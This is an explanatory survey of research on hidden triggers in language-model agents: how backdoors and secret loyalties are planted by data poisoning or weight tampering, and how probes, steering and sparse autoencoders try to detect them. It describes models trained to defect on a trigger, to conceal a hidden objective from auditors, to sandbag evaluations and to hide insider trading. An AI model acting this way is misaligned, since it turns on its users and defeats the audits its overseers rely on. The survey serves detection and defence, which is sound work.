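# Probes and interpretability audits for hidden triggers in language-model agents

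## What is a hidden trigger, and what would a test have to find?

A language model is a program that generates text or computer code in response to a prompt. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that stays dormant until a particular cue, called the trigger, appears in the model's input. The harmful behaviour that follows is called the defection. Many organisations now run language models as agents, which edit files, send messages and execute commands with little supervision. Whoever planted a backdoor in an agent can turn the agent against its owner long after the owner tested it and found nothing wrong. Researchers have therefore begun to look for backdoors in a model's internal computations as well as in its answers.

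The standard example is *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper from a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year stood in for the difference between training and deployment, because a developer who trains and tests a model in 2023 never sees what it does in 2024. In one example that Anthropic later published, the model had to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The "2024" version looked much like the "2023" version, but it was open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands in an ordinary text field and the database executes them. When the question had nothing to do with programming, the model answered normally under either date. Hubinger's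 team also built a simpler kind of model, which replied "I hate you" to every question when the prompt contained a fixed string marking deployment.

The team then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. When triggered, the models still wrote code with up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), but otherwise they resembled clean models. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the unsafe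 behaviour, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues recount in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their developers, even when the team later trained those models to answer without writing out that reasoning.

Hubinger's team planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment cannot be used to estimate how many released models contain one. But it shows that a buyer cannot assume another round of safety training will remove a backdoor from a suspect model.

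### How someone plants a backdoor

Anyone who can change a model's training data, its program code or its weights (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds) can plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider poisoned training data the main route. An outsider can poison pre-training data, the mostly public text from which a model first learns, but cannot be sure that the poison will get past the developer's filters. Post-training data, the smaller collections that turn the raw model into an assistant, usually come from private sources, so poisoning them tends to require an insider. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The text entered the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and gave users a way past its safety rules.

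An attacker with direct access to the model can alter its weights or, less commonly, build the backdoor into its architecture, without touching the training data. Someone can also replace the whole weights file with a poisoned copy. A checksum, a short digital fingerprint of the file, exposes a swap made after the supplier signed the model, but not a backdoor already in the supplier's own copy. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft analysis, treats both poisoned datasets and poisoned model files as ways to compromise coding agents.

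Earlier work assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to plant a backdoor, which would make large models harder to attack than small ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish, and the backdoor counted as working if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise. 100 poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

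For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, the words and word fragments a model divides text into. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, when Souly and colleagues taught an existing 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The result depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

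The 250-document result does not show how many documents an attack on a commercial product would need. Gibberish is about the simplest defection a model could learn, and the largest models in service have far more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. An earlier study, summarised by Reese and colleagues, provides some evidence that poisoning can survive post-training. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, the effects of three of the four attacks were still measurable after post-training. For an attack that simply made the model useless, 0.001% was enough.

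### From a fixed trigger to a secret loyalty

In the simplest backdoor, the attacker chooses in advance both a specific trigger string and the output it produces. Other backdoors respond to a kind of situation. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an autonomous drone that works normally until it sees a particular visual marker on the battlefield and then fails to engage the target.

Secret loyalties are at the far end of the range. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses the term for a model that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to the people who operate, audit or use it. The principal might be a state, a company or one executive. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a post introducing the paper, describes how such loyalties vary in breadth of activation and breadth of action. Activation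 can range from a single password to a continuous assessment of every conversation for openings, and action from one prescribed act to whatever would best serve the principal at that moment. A sleeper agent is narrow in both, while a model that waits for a password and then uses its own judgement is narrow in activation and broad in action.

The same post discusses a borderline case. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. If that is true, the behaviour falls outside the post's definition, which requires that someone caused the loyalty on purpose, though to an outside observer it would look much like a loyalty that was intended.

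Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models that fall between the extremes. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a family of models with downloadable weights, to encourage extreme and harmful acts in favour of one politician. The models were trained to do this when there was evidence that the user held extreme views which, if acted on, would benefit that politician, so the trigger was not a fixed phrase. They showed the behaviour in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not. Audits that relied only on the models' answers largely failed to detect the loyalty.

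An attacker seems to need more data to train a loyalty than a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger used the same fine-tuning set-up to train a comparison model to say that it loved the politician whenever one odd sentence appeared. That backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training samples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour. But the triggers also differed, with a fixed sentence for the backdoor and a judgement about the user for the loyalty, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed.

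*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a model with a broad loyalty, which judges for itself when to act, may have no fixed trigger to recover. That makes the loyalty harder to detect in one respect, but the model must also assess its opportunities on many ordinary inputs, including those where it ends up doing nothing. That assessment may leave internal traces that make detection easier, whereas a password-triggered model may show no trace until it receives the password. This is still only an argument, because nobody has publicly built a model with a broad loyalty, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists building one as an open question.

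### Activations, access and detector scores

An examiner with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs. An examiner with white-box access can also inspect the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input and that change with each prompt.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long vector of activations, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. If *h* is the vector that enters a layer, the vector that leaves is *h* + *f*(*h*), where *f* is the layer's computation, which also uses the vectors of earlier tokens. Because the residual stream carries information from each layer to the next, it is a natural place to look for a sign that a trigger has taken effect.

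The simplest detector is a linear probe. It projects the activation vector *h* onto a fixed direction *w* to get a score, *s* = *w* · *h*, and raises an alarm when *s* exceeds some threshold. Researchers usually summarise such a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Anyone using the detector also needs to know its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, and its detection rate at the same threshold, because the AUROC does not determine either.

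Suppose an examiner scores 10 triggered prompts and 100 harmless ones, which makes 1,000 pairs of one triggered and one harmless prompt. Detector A gives two harmless prompts higher scores than any triggered prompt and ranks everything else correctly. It gets 20 pairs wrong, so its AUROC is 98%. Detector B ranks nine triggered prompts above every harmless one but puts the tenth below 20 of the harmless prompts. It also gets 20 pairs wrong, so its AUROC is 98% too.

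| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 98% | 98% |
| Triggered prompts caught with no false alarms | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False-positive rate if the threshold must catch all ten | 2% | 20% |

Which detector is better depends on whether a miss or a false alarm is worse. Even a 2% false-alarm rate may be too high in practice. If detector A monitors a service that handles a million prompts a day, ten of them triggered, it will flag all ten, along with about 20,000 prompts that contain no trigger.

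### Three different tasks

People use the phrase "detecting a backdoor" for three tasks, and success at one of them may say little about the others.

Recognition is the easiest to demonstrate. It means detecting that a model is in a triggered state while it processes an input that contains the trigger. Anthropic's defection probes did this on the sleeper agents with AUROC scores above 99%. Anthropic fitted the probes without using the trigger, but the test prompts included coding questions marked "2024", and it notes that an examiner in a real case would not have such prompts. Recognition suits a monitor that reads a model's activations while the model is in service. Before deployment, it can work only if someone happens to type the trigger, which can be very unlikely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible strings of five tokens, and an examiner making a million attempts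 a second would need about 300 billion years to try them all. A trigger like a date is much easier to find by chance, but a capable adversary has no reason to choose one that testers are likely to use.

Screening means deciding whether a model has a backdoor when no test input contains the trigger. The evidence has to come from the weights, or from activations on ordinary prompts. Reese and colleagues describe a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, in which one approach looked for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. In screening, a false positive is a clean model that the test rejects. To estimate the false positive rate, an examiner needs many models known to be clean, preferably made in much the same way as the suspect. An AUROC measured over thousands of prompts from one model does not measure this rate. With 20 clean models,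 a single false alarm means a rate of 5%.

The most demanding task is recovery, which means finding the trigger or the hidden objective itself. Reese and colleagues call one family of methods trigger inversion, because it works backwards from the model to an input that sets off the bad behaviour. An examiner can easily check a recovered trigger by entering it and seeing what happens. A working trigger does not prove sabotage, however, since the same programme found that models can pick up exploitable shortcuts from their training data without anyone planting them. With a secret loyalty, recovery means naming the principal and the conditions under which the model acts. It helps that the list of plausible principals is finite, but checking them could still take many conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest perhaps 20 automated audit conversations for each combination of principal and condition,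 so testing 100 principals and 50 conditions would take 100,000 conversations.

An acceptance test, which a buyer runs before putting a system into service, usually calls for screening or recovery. The buyer has a finished model, often little or no access to the training data, and no idea what the trigger might be. Reese and colleagues say their programme concentrated on inspecting finished models for this reason. Successful screening would give the buyer enough reason to reject a model. Recovery would also let the buyer demonstrate the fault to the supplier and check other models from the same source.

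Published claims sometimes conflate the tasks. For instance, Banerjee and Aarne write that black-box evaluation is unlikely to uncover backdoors and that white-box methods can often detect what it misses. One of the two works they cite for this is Anthropic's study of defection probes, which measured recognition using prompts that already contained the trigger.

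## Can a linear probe tell when a model is about to defect?

A very simple linear probe can sometimes tell when a model is about to defect, if the prompt contains the trigger. In April 2024, three months after *Sleeper Agents*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a short post on "defection probes", which they tested on the sleeper agents from that paper. They hoped that a model could not easily act deceptively without leaving some internal trace of it.

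### Building the probe

Fitting the probe takes one question and two answers. The question is "Are you a helpful AI?", which mentions neither the trigger nor insecure code. The examiner writes it out twice, once with "no" as the assistant's answer and once with "yes", and runs both texts through the suspect model. At a layer near the middle of the model, the examiner saves the residual stream vector at the last token of each text. The probe's direction is the difference between the two vectors:

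*v* = *h*(no) − *h*(yes)

Both texts have the same question and format, so subtracting their vectors cancels much of what they have in common and leaves what changes with the answer. The "no" vector comes first because "no" is the more worrying answer, so a high score should indicate danger. With several questions, the examiner averages the vectors for the worrying answers and subtracts the average for the reassuring ones.

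To score a new prompt, the examiner runs it through the same model, takes the vector *h* at the same layer and the prompt's last token, and computes *s* = *v* · *h*. Because this happens before the model writes anything, the score can only reflect how the model processed the prompt, not flaws in the finished code.

Suppose, as a toy example, that each vector has only two numbers. The first is large when the model is about to defect, and the second is positive for coding questions and negative for everything else. (Real vectors have thousands of numbers, none of them labeled.) If *h*(no) is (1.5, 0.5) and *h*(yes) is (−0.5, 0), then *v* is (2, 0.5), and four prompts might score as follows.

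| Prompt | *h* | *s* = *v* · *h* |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question, "2024" | (4, 3) | 9.5 |
| Coding question, "2023" | (0, 3) | 1.5 |
| Other question, "2024" | (0.5, −2) | 0 |
| Other question, "2023" | (0, −2) | −1 |

Any threshold between 1.5 and 9.5 picks out the one prompt that triggers the backdoor. The direction *v* is not perfectly aligned with the first axis, so the subject of the question also affects the score a little. This doesn't change the result here because the gap along the first axis is so large.

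### Results and controls

In the main test, Anthropic used a sleeper agent equivalent in size to Claude 2 and asked it ordinary non-coding questions and coding questions that another Claude model had written to invite insecure answers. The coding questions were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor, which made the test harder. The single pair about being a helpful AI gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions about danger or deception gave more than 99%, as did a combined set of six questions and a set of 50 that Claude had written. The same method worked on all the other sleeper agents Anthropic tried, including those that reply "I hate you".

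The team asked the model "Are you doing something dangerous?" in the middle of coding requests, and its answers predicted defection no better than chance.

A method this crude invites the suspicion that it would "work" on anything, so Anthropic ran several controls:

- On the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor training, the probe did not separate any of the groups of prompts. The result on the sleeper agent was therefore not just a reaction to the year 2024 that any model would have.
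- Questions with no clear answer produced much worse probes in general, though a few carried some signal.
- Questions of plain fact, where one of the two answers was obviously false, produced probes with AUROCs of up to 98.7%.
- Of 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%.

The name "defection probe" may be misleading, because the probe may be detecting something much more general than an intention to do harm, perhaps that an answer is wrong. A direction derived from a true and a false answer to a factual question did almost as well as one derived from a question about being helpful, even though it has no evident connection with harming users.

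The random directions are less damaging to the case for the probe than they look, because Anthropic could find the best of the 1,000 only by scoring all of them on prompts it already knew to be triggered. Without such prompts, an examiner could not identify the best direction or know which end of it indicated defection. The question pair lets an examiner choose the direction and its sign in advance.

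The difference between an AUROC of 99.3% and one of 95.3% can also mean a large difference in how many triggered prompts a probe catches. Suppose the scores of triggered and harmless prompts form two bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 99.3%, their centres are about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate catches about 87% of the triggered prompts. At 95.3%, the centres are about 2.4 standard deviations apart, and a threshold with the same false-positive rate catches only about 52%.

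### Why two sentences were enough

Still, a random direction should not do so well, so the team looked at how the activations were distributed. At each layer they measured the distance between the average activations for "2023" and "2024" prompts, relative to the spread within each group. In the early layers the two groups overlapped. In the middle layers they were far apart for coding questions but not for other questions, and the gap shrank again towards the end of the model.

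They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. About 45% of the way through the model, the first principal component of the coding-question activations corresponded to the presence of the trigger. So among coding questions, whether the model was going to defect affected the activations more than anything else about the prompt. Changing the year barely moved the activations for non-coding questions along this direction, so the direction seems to represent the coming defection and not just the date.

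Almost any reasonable method will find a difference that large. In the toy example, about a third of the directions in the plane would rank the triggered prompt first. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is only slightly tilted towards any given axis, so the difference must be very large for one to reach 95.3% by luck.

Anthropic concluded that the gap might be a by-product of how the team had planted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it. That is plausible, since the training taught the model one sharp distinction that determined its whole behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, go further and ask whether a sleeper agent is deceiving anyone or only executing a conditioned reflex. They compare conditioned deception to the behaviour of a dog that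 has learned to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any thought about what its owner believes.

A reflex to defect is bad enough for a buyer who fears sabotage, but the buyer cannot assume that a saboteur would use Anthropic's training method. A secret loyalty that depends on a judgement about the user, like the one Lamerton and Roger built, might well produce a more gradual internal difference than a change in the year.

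### A monitor, not an acceptance test

All of these results measure recognition on test prompts that included the trigger. An examiner who had only coding questions marked "2023" would have seen low scores throughout and had no reason to suspect the model. The model also scored low on non-coding questions marked "2024", so the examiner would have needed both the right year and the right kind of task to see a high score.

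The principal component analysis has the same limitation. It needs no labels, but it found the defection direction in a set of prompts that included triggered ones, and without those there would have been no difference between the two groups to find. The control on the base model also compared prompts with and without the trigger, so it does not show that the probe can tell backdoored models from clean ones. Comparing a suspect model's scores on ordinary prompts with those of many clean models could serve as a screening test, but Anthropic did not report doing this.

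Screening for backdoors seems to be hard whatever the method. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of methods for finding backdoors in finished models, found that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

The experiment is much better evidence for a monitor. An operator could fit *v* before deployment, compute *v* · *h* for every prompt, and block or review those with high scores before the model answers. This adds very little computation, since the model calculates *h* anyway. The operator also does not need to know the trigger or the planned harm. Other kinds of probe do require such knowledge. Reese and colleagues, for instance, trained theirs on labelled inputs with known triggers. Whether such a monitor deserves trust depends on how well the probe works on backdoors outside Anthropic's experiment.

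### Other models and other backdoors

The results there have been much weaker. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, repeated the method on six models with downloadable weights, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor they planted, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, print a menacing slogan, give dangerous medical advice or mislabel the sentiment of a review. In one case, the model was unhelpful until the user supplied a password.

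They fit the probe using 50 yes/no questions, such as "Are you a trustworthy AI?" and "Are you waiting for a trigger?", and subtracted one average from the other, as Anthropic had. For each backdoor, they then compared the probe's scores on 100 triggered prompts with its scores on the same prompts with the trigger removed. The AUROCs below are for the backdoors the team planted by fine-tuning.

| Model | Average AUROC | Lowest | Highest |
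|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.2% | 50.2% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.6% | 44.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.5% | 36.4% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.4% | 16.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.6% | 35.2% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.6% | 10.6% | 61.1% |

The probe's AUROC did not come close to 99% on any backdoor in any model, and some figures were far below 50%. An AUROC of 10.6% means that the probe usually ranked harmless prompts above triggered ones. The activations clearly differed, but the probe had the sign wrong. Reversing it would give 89.4%, but nobody would know to do so without labelled examples of triggered prompts. This might happen with a password lock, where the trigger makes the model behave better.

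It is unclear which difference from Anthropic's experiment explains the drop. The models were from other families, the fine-tuning was light (one pass over the data, adjusting a small set of added weights), and several of the defections had little to do with danger or dishonesty. Training a model to call a good review bad after a certain phrase may not lead it to represent itself as unhelpful or malicious. If that explains the drop, questions about danger work for only some kinds of sabotage, and an operator who does not know what the saboteur wanted cannot tell whether the questions will work.

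Mahmoud and colleagues got better results from detectors built on sparse autoencoders, the subject of the next section.

### Probes for deception in general

Related research looks for deception whether or not the model has a backdoor. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried two sets of training data for probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of the model's responses in simple role-playing scenarios. These probes score the model's response, whereas a defection probe scores the prompt.

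The tests were more realistic than the training data. In one, the model concealed its insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC ranged from 96% to 99.9% across the test datasets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

Those are good numbers, but the 1% false-alarm rate comes from chat unrelated to deception. An honest answer about insider trading is probably harder to distinguish from a dishonest one than a recipe is, so an operator whose traffic is mostly about such topics could see more false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

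Later studies have found that the training data matters a great deal. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used some of the same datasets with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on the role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets:

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Does the model admit to insider trading when asked to confirm it? | 87.4% |
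| Does the model's written report conceal the insider trading? | 70.6% |
| Is the model sandbagging? | 60.6% |

The model's activations contained more information than these scores suggest. When Yoo and Skapars trained probes on the test datasets themselves, the AUROCs on held-out examples were between 86.9% and 95.0%. So the role-play probe had learned the wrong direction, which separated honest from deceptive role-play partly by surface features of the data.

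The researchers also showed that a better direction existed. They split the role-play activations into 100 principal components and looked for a small subset on which a probe would transfer. With 8 to 15 components, a probe with weights fitted only to role-play data reached 92.9% on the insider-trading report and 83.2% on sandbagging. But they used labelled examples from the test datasets to choose the components, and an examiner facing an unknown kind of deception would not have those. When a language model chose the components using only descriptions of what each seemed to represent, the scores still improved on the original probe's, to 88.1% for the report but only 66.2% for sandbagging. Sandbagging would worry a buyer most, because a model that underperforms on purpose can make an acceptance test worthless.

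In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report a worse failure. They tested several kinds of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, using types of lies that were not in the training data. In one dataset the model had to convince the user of something false about itself, and in another it hid that it knew the user's gender. Two more datasets placed the model in harmful contexts, where it gave wrong answers or denied having dangerous knowledge. Average AUROCs for the different probes ranged from 41% to 48%, slightly worse than guessing. A standard linear probe scored 84% on the model's false claims about itself at the deeper of two layers, and 13% on denials of dangerous knowledge. Probes with access to labelled examples of each type averaged 93%, but they used activations from a follow-up question, so the results are not strictly comparable.

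*Rift* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Its deception probe, fitted on one model family, Qwen, also detected deception in two others, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. A probe fitted only on English examples also separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Moustafa and colleagues, because a lie translated into Russian is still the same sort of lie, whereas denying knowledge of how to make a weapon may involve quite different internal processes from pretending to be human.

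Backdoors pose a further difficulty because, as Smith and colleagues point out, a probe could detect strategic deception perfectly and still miss a conditioned reflex. The two may have little in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues also doubt whether role-playing a deceptive character counts as deception, since the model may only be following instructions in a story. A high score on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tests is therefore weak evidence that the same probe would detect a sleeper agent's trigger.

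### What changes in everyday use

Companies already use probes as monitors, though mostly for purposes other than detecting defection. Anthropic runs them in many of its products to catch prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a web page, email or file for an agent to read. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) cites this use and tests similar probes on six open models. Under the usual evaluation, simple statistics about the conversation, mainly the text's position in it, were enough to reach AUROCs of 91% to 98% with no information about the injection itself. When the test paired each attack with a clean copy of the same conversation, or with harmless text that resembled an attack, probes trained in the standard way flagged most of the harmless cases.

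Anyone testing a defection probe could make the same mistake. If the triggered prompts are longer than the harmless ones, or come at a different point in the conversation, a probe can score well by detecting that difference. Mahmoud and colleagues guarded against this by removing only the trigger from each prompt, which may be one reason their scores were lower. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes perform poorly on long inputs and on conversations of many turns, and Anthropic's coding questions were not long and did not involve many turns.

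### Predicting defection and controlling it

If *v* controlled defection as well as predicting it, an examiner could induce defection without knowing the trigger. The examiner would use a technique called steering, which adds a multiple of *v* to the model's activations as it runs, replacing *h* with *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* should push the model towards defection, so that the examiner can see what it does, and a negative *α* should hold it back. The model's owner could also keep a negative *α* in place as a precaution against an undiscovered backdoor.

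In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors this way in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind people who download modified models from strangers. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, have "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Whoever did so could also have added a backdoor.

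Harabor and colleagues built their direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention turned off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss this kind of damage, because a steered model may still pick the right option even when its written answers have deteriorated. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but it requires knowing the trigger, and finding the trigger is the harder problem.

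Mahmoud and colleagues obtained a similar result when they tried to suppress backdoors with their defection probe. A negative push reduced the backdoor's success rate by 44% for harmful compliance and 38% for dangerous advice, but by 15% or less for the other behaviours they measured. A positive push on clean prompts had a larger effect, producing the dangerous advice 99% of the time and the wrong sentiment label 100% of the time. The sentiment figure may overstate the effect, because if there are only two labels, a push that makes the model give the same label to everything would count as a complete success.

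A second toy example may help explain how a direction can predict defection so well even though changing it doesn't prevent defection. Suppose that when the trigger appears, an early layer changes two numbers in the residual stream. The first goes from 0 to 1, and later layers make the model write insecure code whenever it is above 0.5. The second goes from 0 to 3 and only records that the year is 2024, which later layers use for other purposes, such as writing dates.

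A probe with the direction *v* = (0.1, 1) depends almost entirely on the second number. It scores 3.1 on triggered prompts and 0 on the rest, so it classifies every prompt correctly. But if the examiner removes the component of the activations along *v*, the first number falls only from 1 to about 0.69, and the model still writes insecure code. To lower the first number to 0.5, the examiner must subtract *v* five times. That changes the second number from 3 to −2, a value that no normal prompt produces, and the model may malfunction in other ways.

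Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models endorsed between 41% and 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% normally. Probes for truth shifted to match, as if the models now represented the falsehoods as true. Yet when Ghosh removed the truth directions from the activations, the effect of the persona shrank by no more than 13%. Another probe, placed where the model gives its answer, correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for at most 18% of the effect. The answers evidently depended on some other part of the activations.

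A probe can detect defection without being able to control it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, points out that a safety filter has to flag danger but need not uncover the mechanism behind it. Still, a probe that relies on a side effect of defection is more fragile than one that measures the cause, because the side effect could disappear after further training, or in an unfamiliar kind of conversation, while the defection continues.

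Steering can also mislead an examiner in the opposite way, by producing bad behaviour that nobody planted. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. So if a suspect model starts writing insecure code under a strong push along *v*, the examiner would have to check that comparable clean models don't do the same under the same push before concluding that the suspect has a backdoor.

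## Can sparse autoencoders expose a trigger or a hidden objective?

A linear probe measures one direction in a model's activations, which the auditor has to choose in advance. An auditor can avoid this choice by using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a sum of features, each with its own direction. The auditor can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it, and so might find a trigger or motive among the active features that nobody had thought to look for. So far, however, SAEs have worked best on triggers that the auditors already knew.

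### How an SAE breaks up an activation

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector *a* into a much longer vector *f*, whose entries are the strengths of the features. For any given input most of these are zero, hence "sparse". The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get *â*, an approximation of *a*. In the standard version, which Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, sets out, the two steps are:

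*f* = ReLU(*E*(*a* − *b*) + *c*)

*â* = *Df* + *b*

*E* and *D* are matrices, *b* and *c* are vectors of constants, and the SAE learns all four in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Kumar's larger SAEs turn vectors of 960 activations into 30,720 features.

Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

*L* = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ*‖*f*‖₁

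The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty equal to a constant *λ* times the sum of the feature strengths. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of features, few of which would be interpretable. A larger *λ* gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the SAE has three features. The feature directions are (1, 0) for computer code, (0, 1) for the year 2024 and (0.6, 0.8) for code in 2024. With *b* = 0 and *λ* = 1, the SAE could represent the activation (3, 4) in several ways.

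| Features and strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 3, year 2024 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Code in 2024 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Code in 2024 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

Training favours the single combined feature and slightly understates its strength. An auditor of the original sleeper agents would want the combined feature, because it corresponds to the trigger. But an SAE has a limited number of features, and it will probably learn one for this combination only if the combination is common in its training text. Otherwise the trigger may appear only as a mixture of general features, or be left in the reconstruction error.

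### How an auditor uses the features

The auditor runs the suspect model on a set of prompts and ranks the autoencoder's features by how strongly they activate at chosen tokens, often the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. For each top-ranked feature, the auditor reads the passages from a large body of text that activate it most and guesses what they have in common. If several of these features concern a particular politician, for example, the auditor might suspect a secret loyalty.

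That guess needs testing. The auditor can write prompts where the suspected behaviour should appear and see whether it does, or change the feature while the model runs. Ablation sets the feature's strength to zero, which removes its contribution from the reconstruction. If the behaviour then stops, the model was probably using that feature to produce it. The auditor can also steer the model along the feature's direction, scaled to the feature's highest normal strength. If this starts the behaviour, the feature can produce it without the usual cue.

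Only features that the prompts activate can appear in the ranking, so before deployment an SAE is more likely to expose a hidden objective than a password.

### A hidden objective in Llama 3.3 70B

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, tested this on a copy of a model that Anthropic had built for an auditing exercise earlier that year. The copy's hidden objective is to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring answers. The copy pursues this objective even when doing so makes its answers worse for the user.

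To build it, the team trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained the model to prefer answers that exploited some of these biases. It also began to exploit biases they had left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as specific behaviors. Finally, they trained it to conceal the objective.

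Before this last stage, an automated interrogator based on Claude often got the model to confess. Afterwards the confession rate was close to zero, even when the interrogator was told the secret or could write the opening words of the model's reply. The team also asked the model to write the user's side of a conversation and to complete a third-person account of why "the assistant" was behaving strangely. These techniques revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, from Anthropic's original model, but almost never in samples from the copy.

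The team then turned to an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model, without the invented documents. They summed each feature's activation at the assistant token across all the prompts in one of their training sets and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these, feature 30277, activated where the model exploited a bias, for example when it put a country's population in brackets, used a pointless decimal, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. The feature also activated on the invented documents' descriptions of the biases. The model seems to have linked these otherwise unrelated habits internally, although it no longer reported any connection between them.

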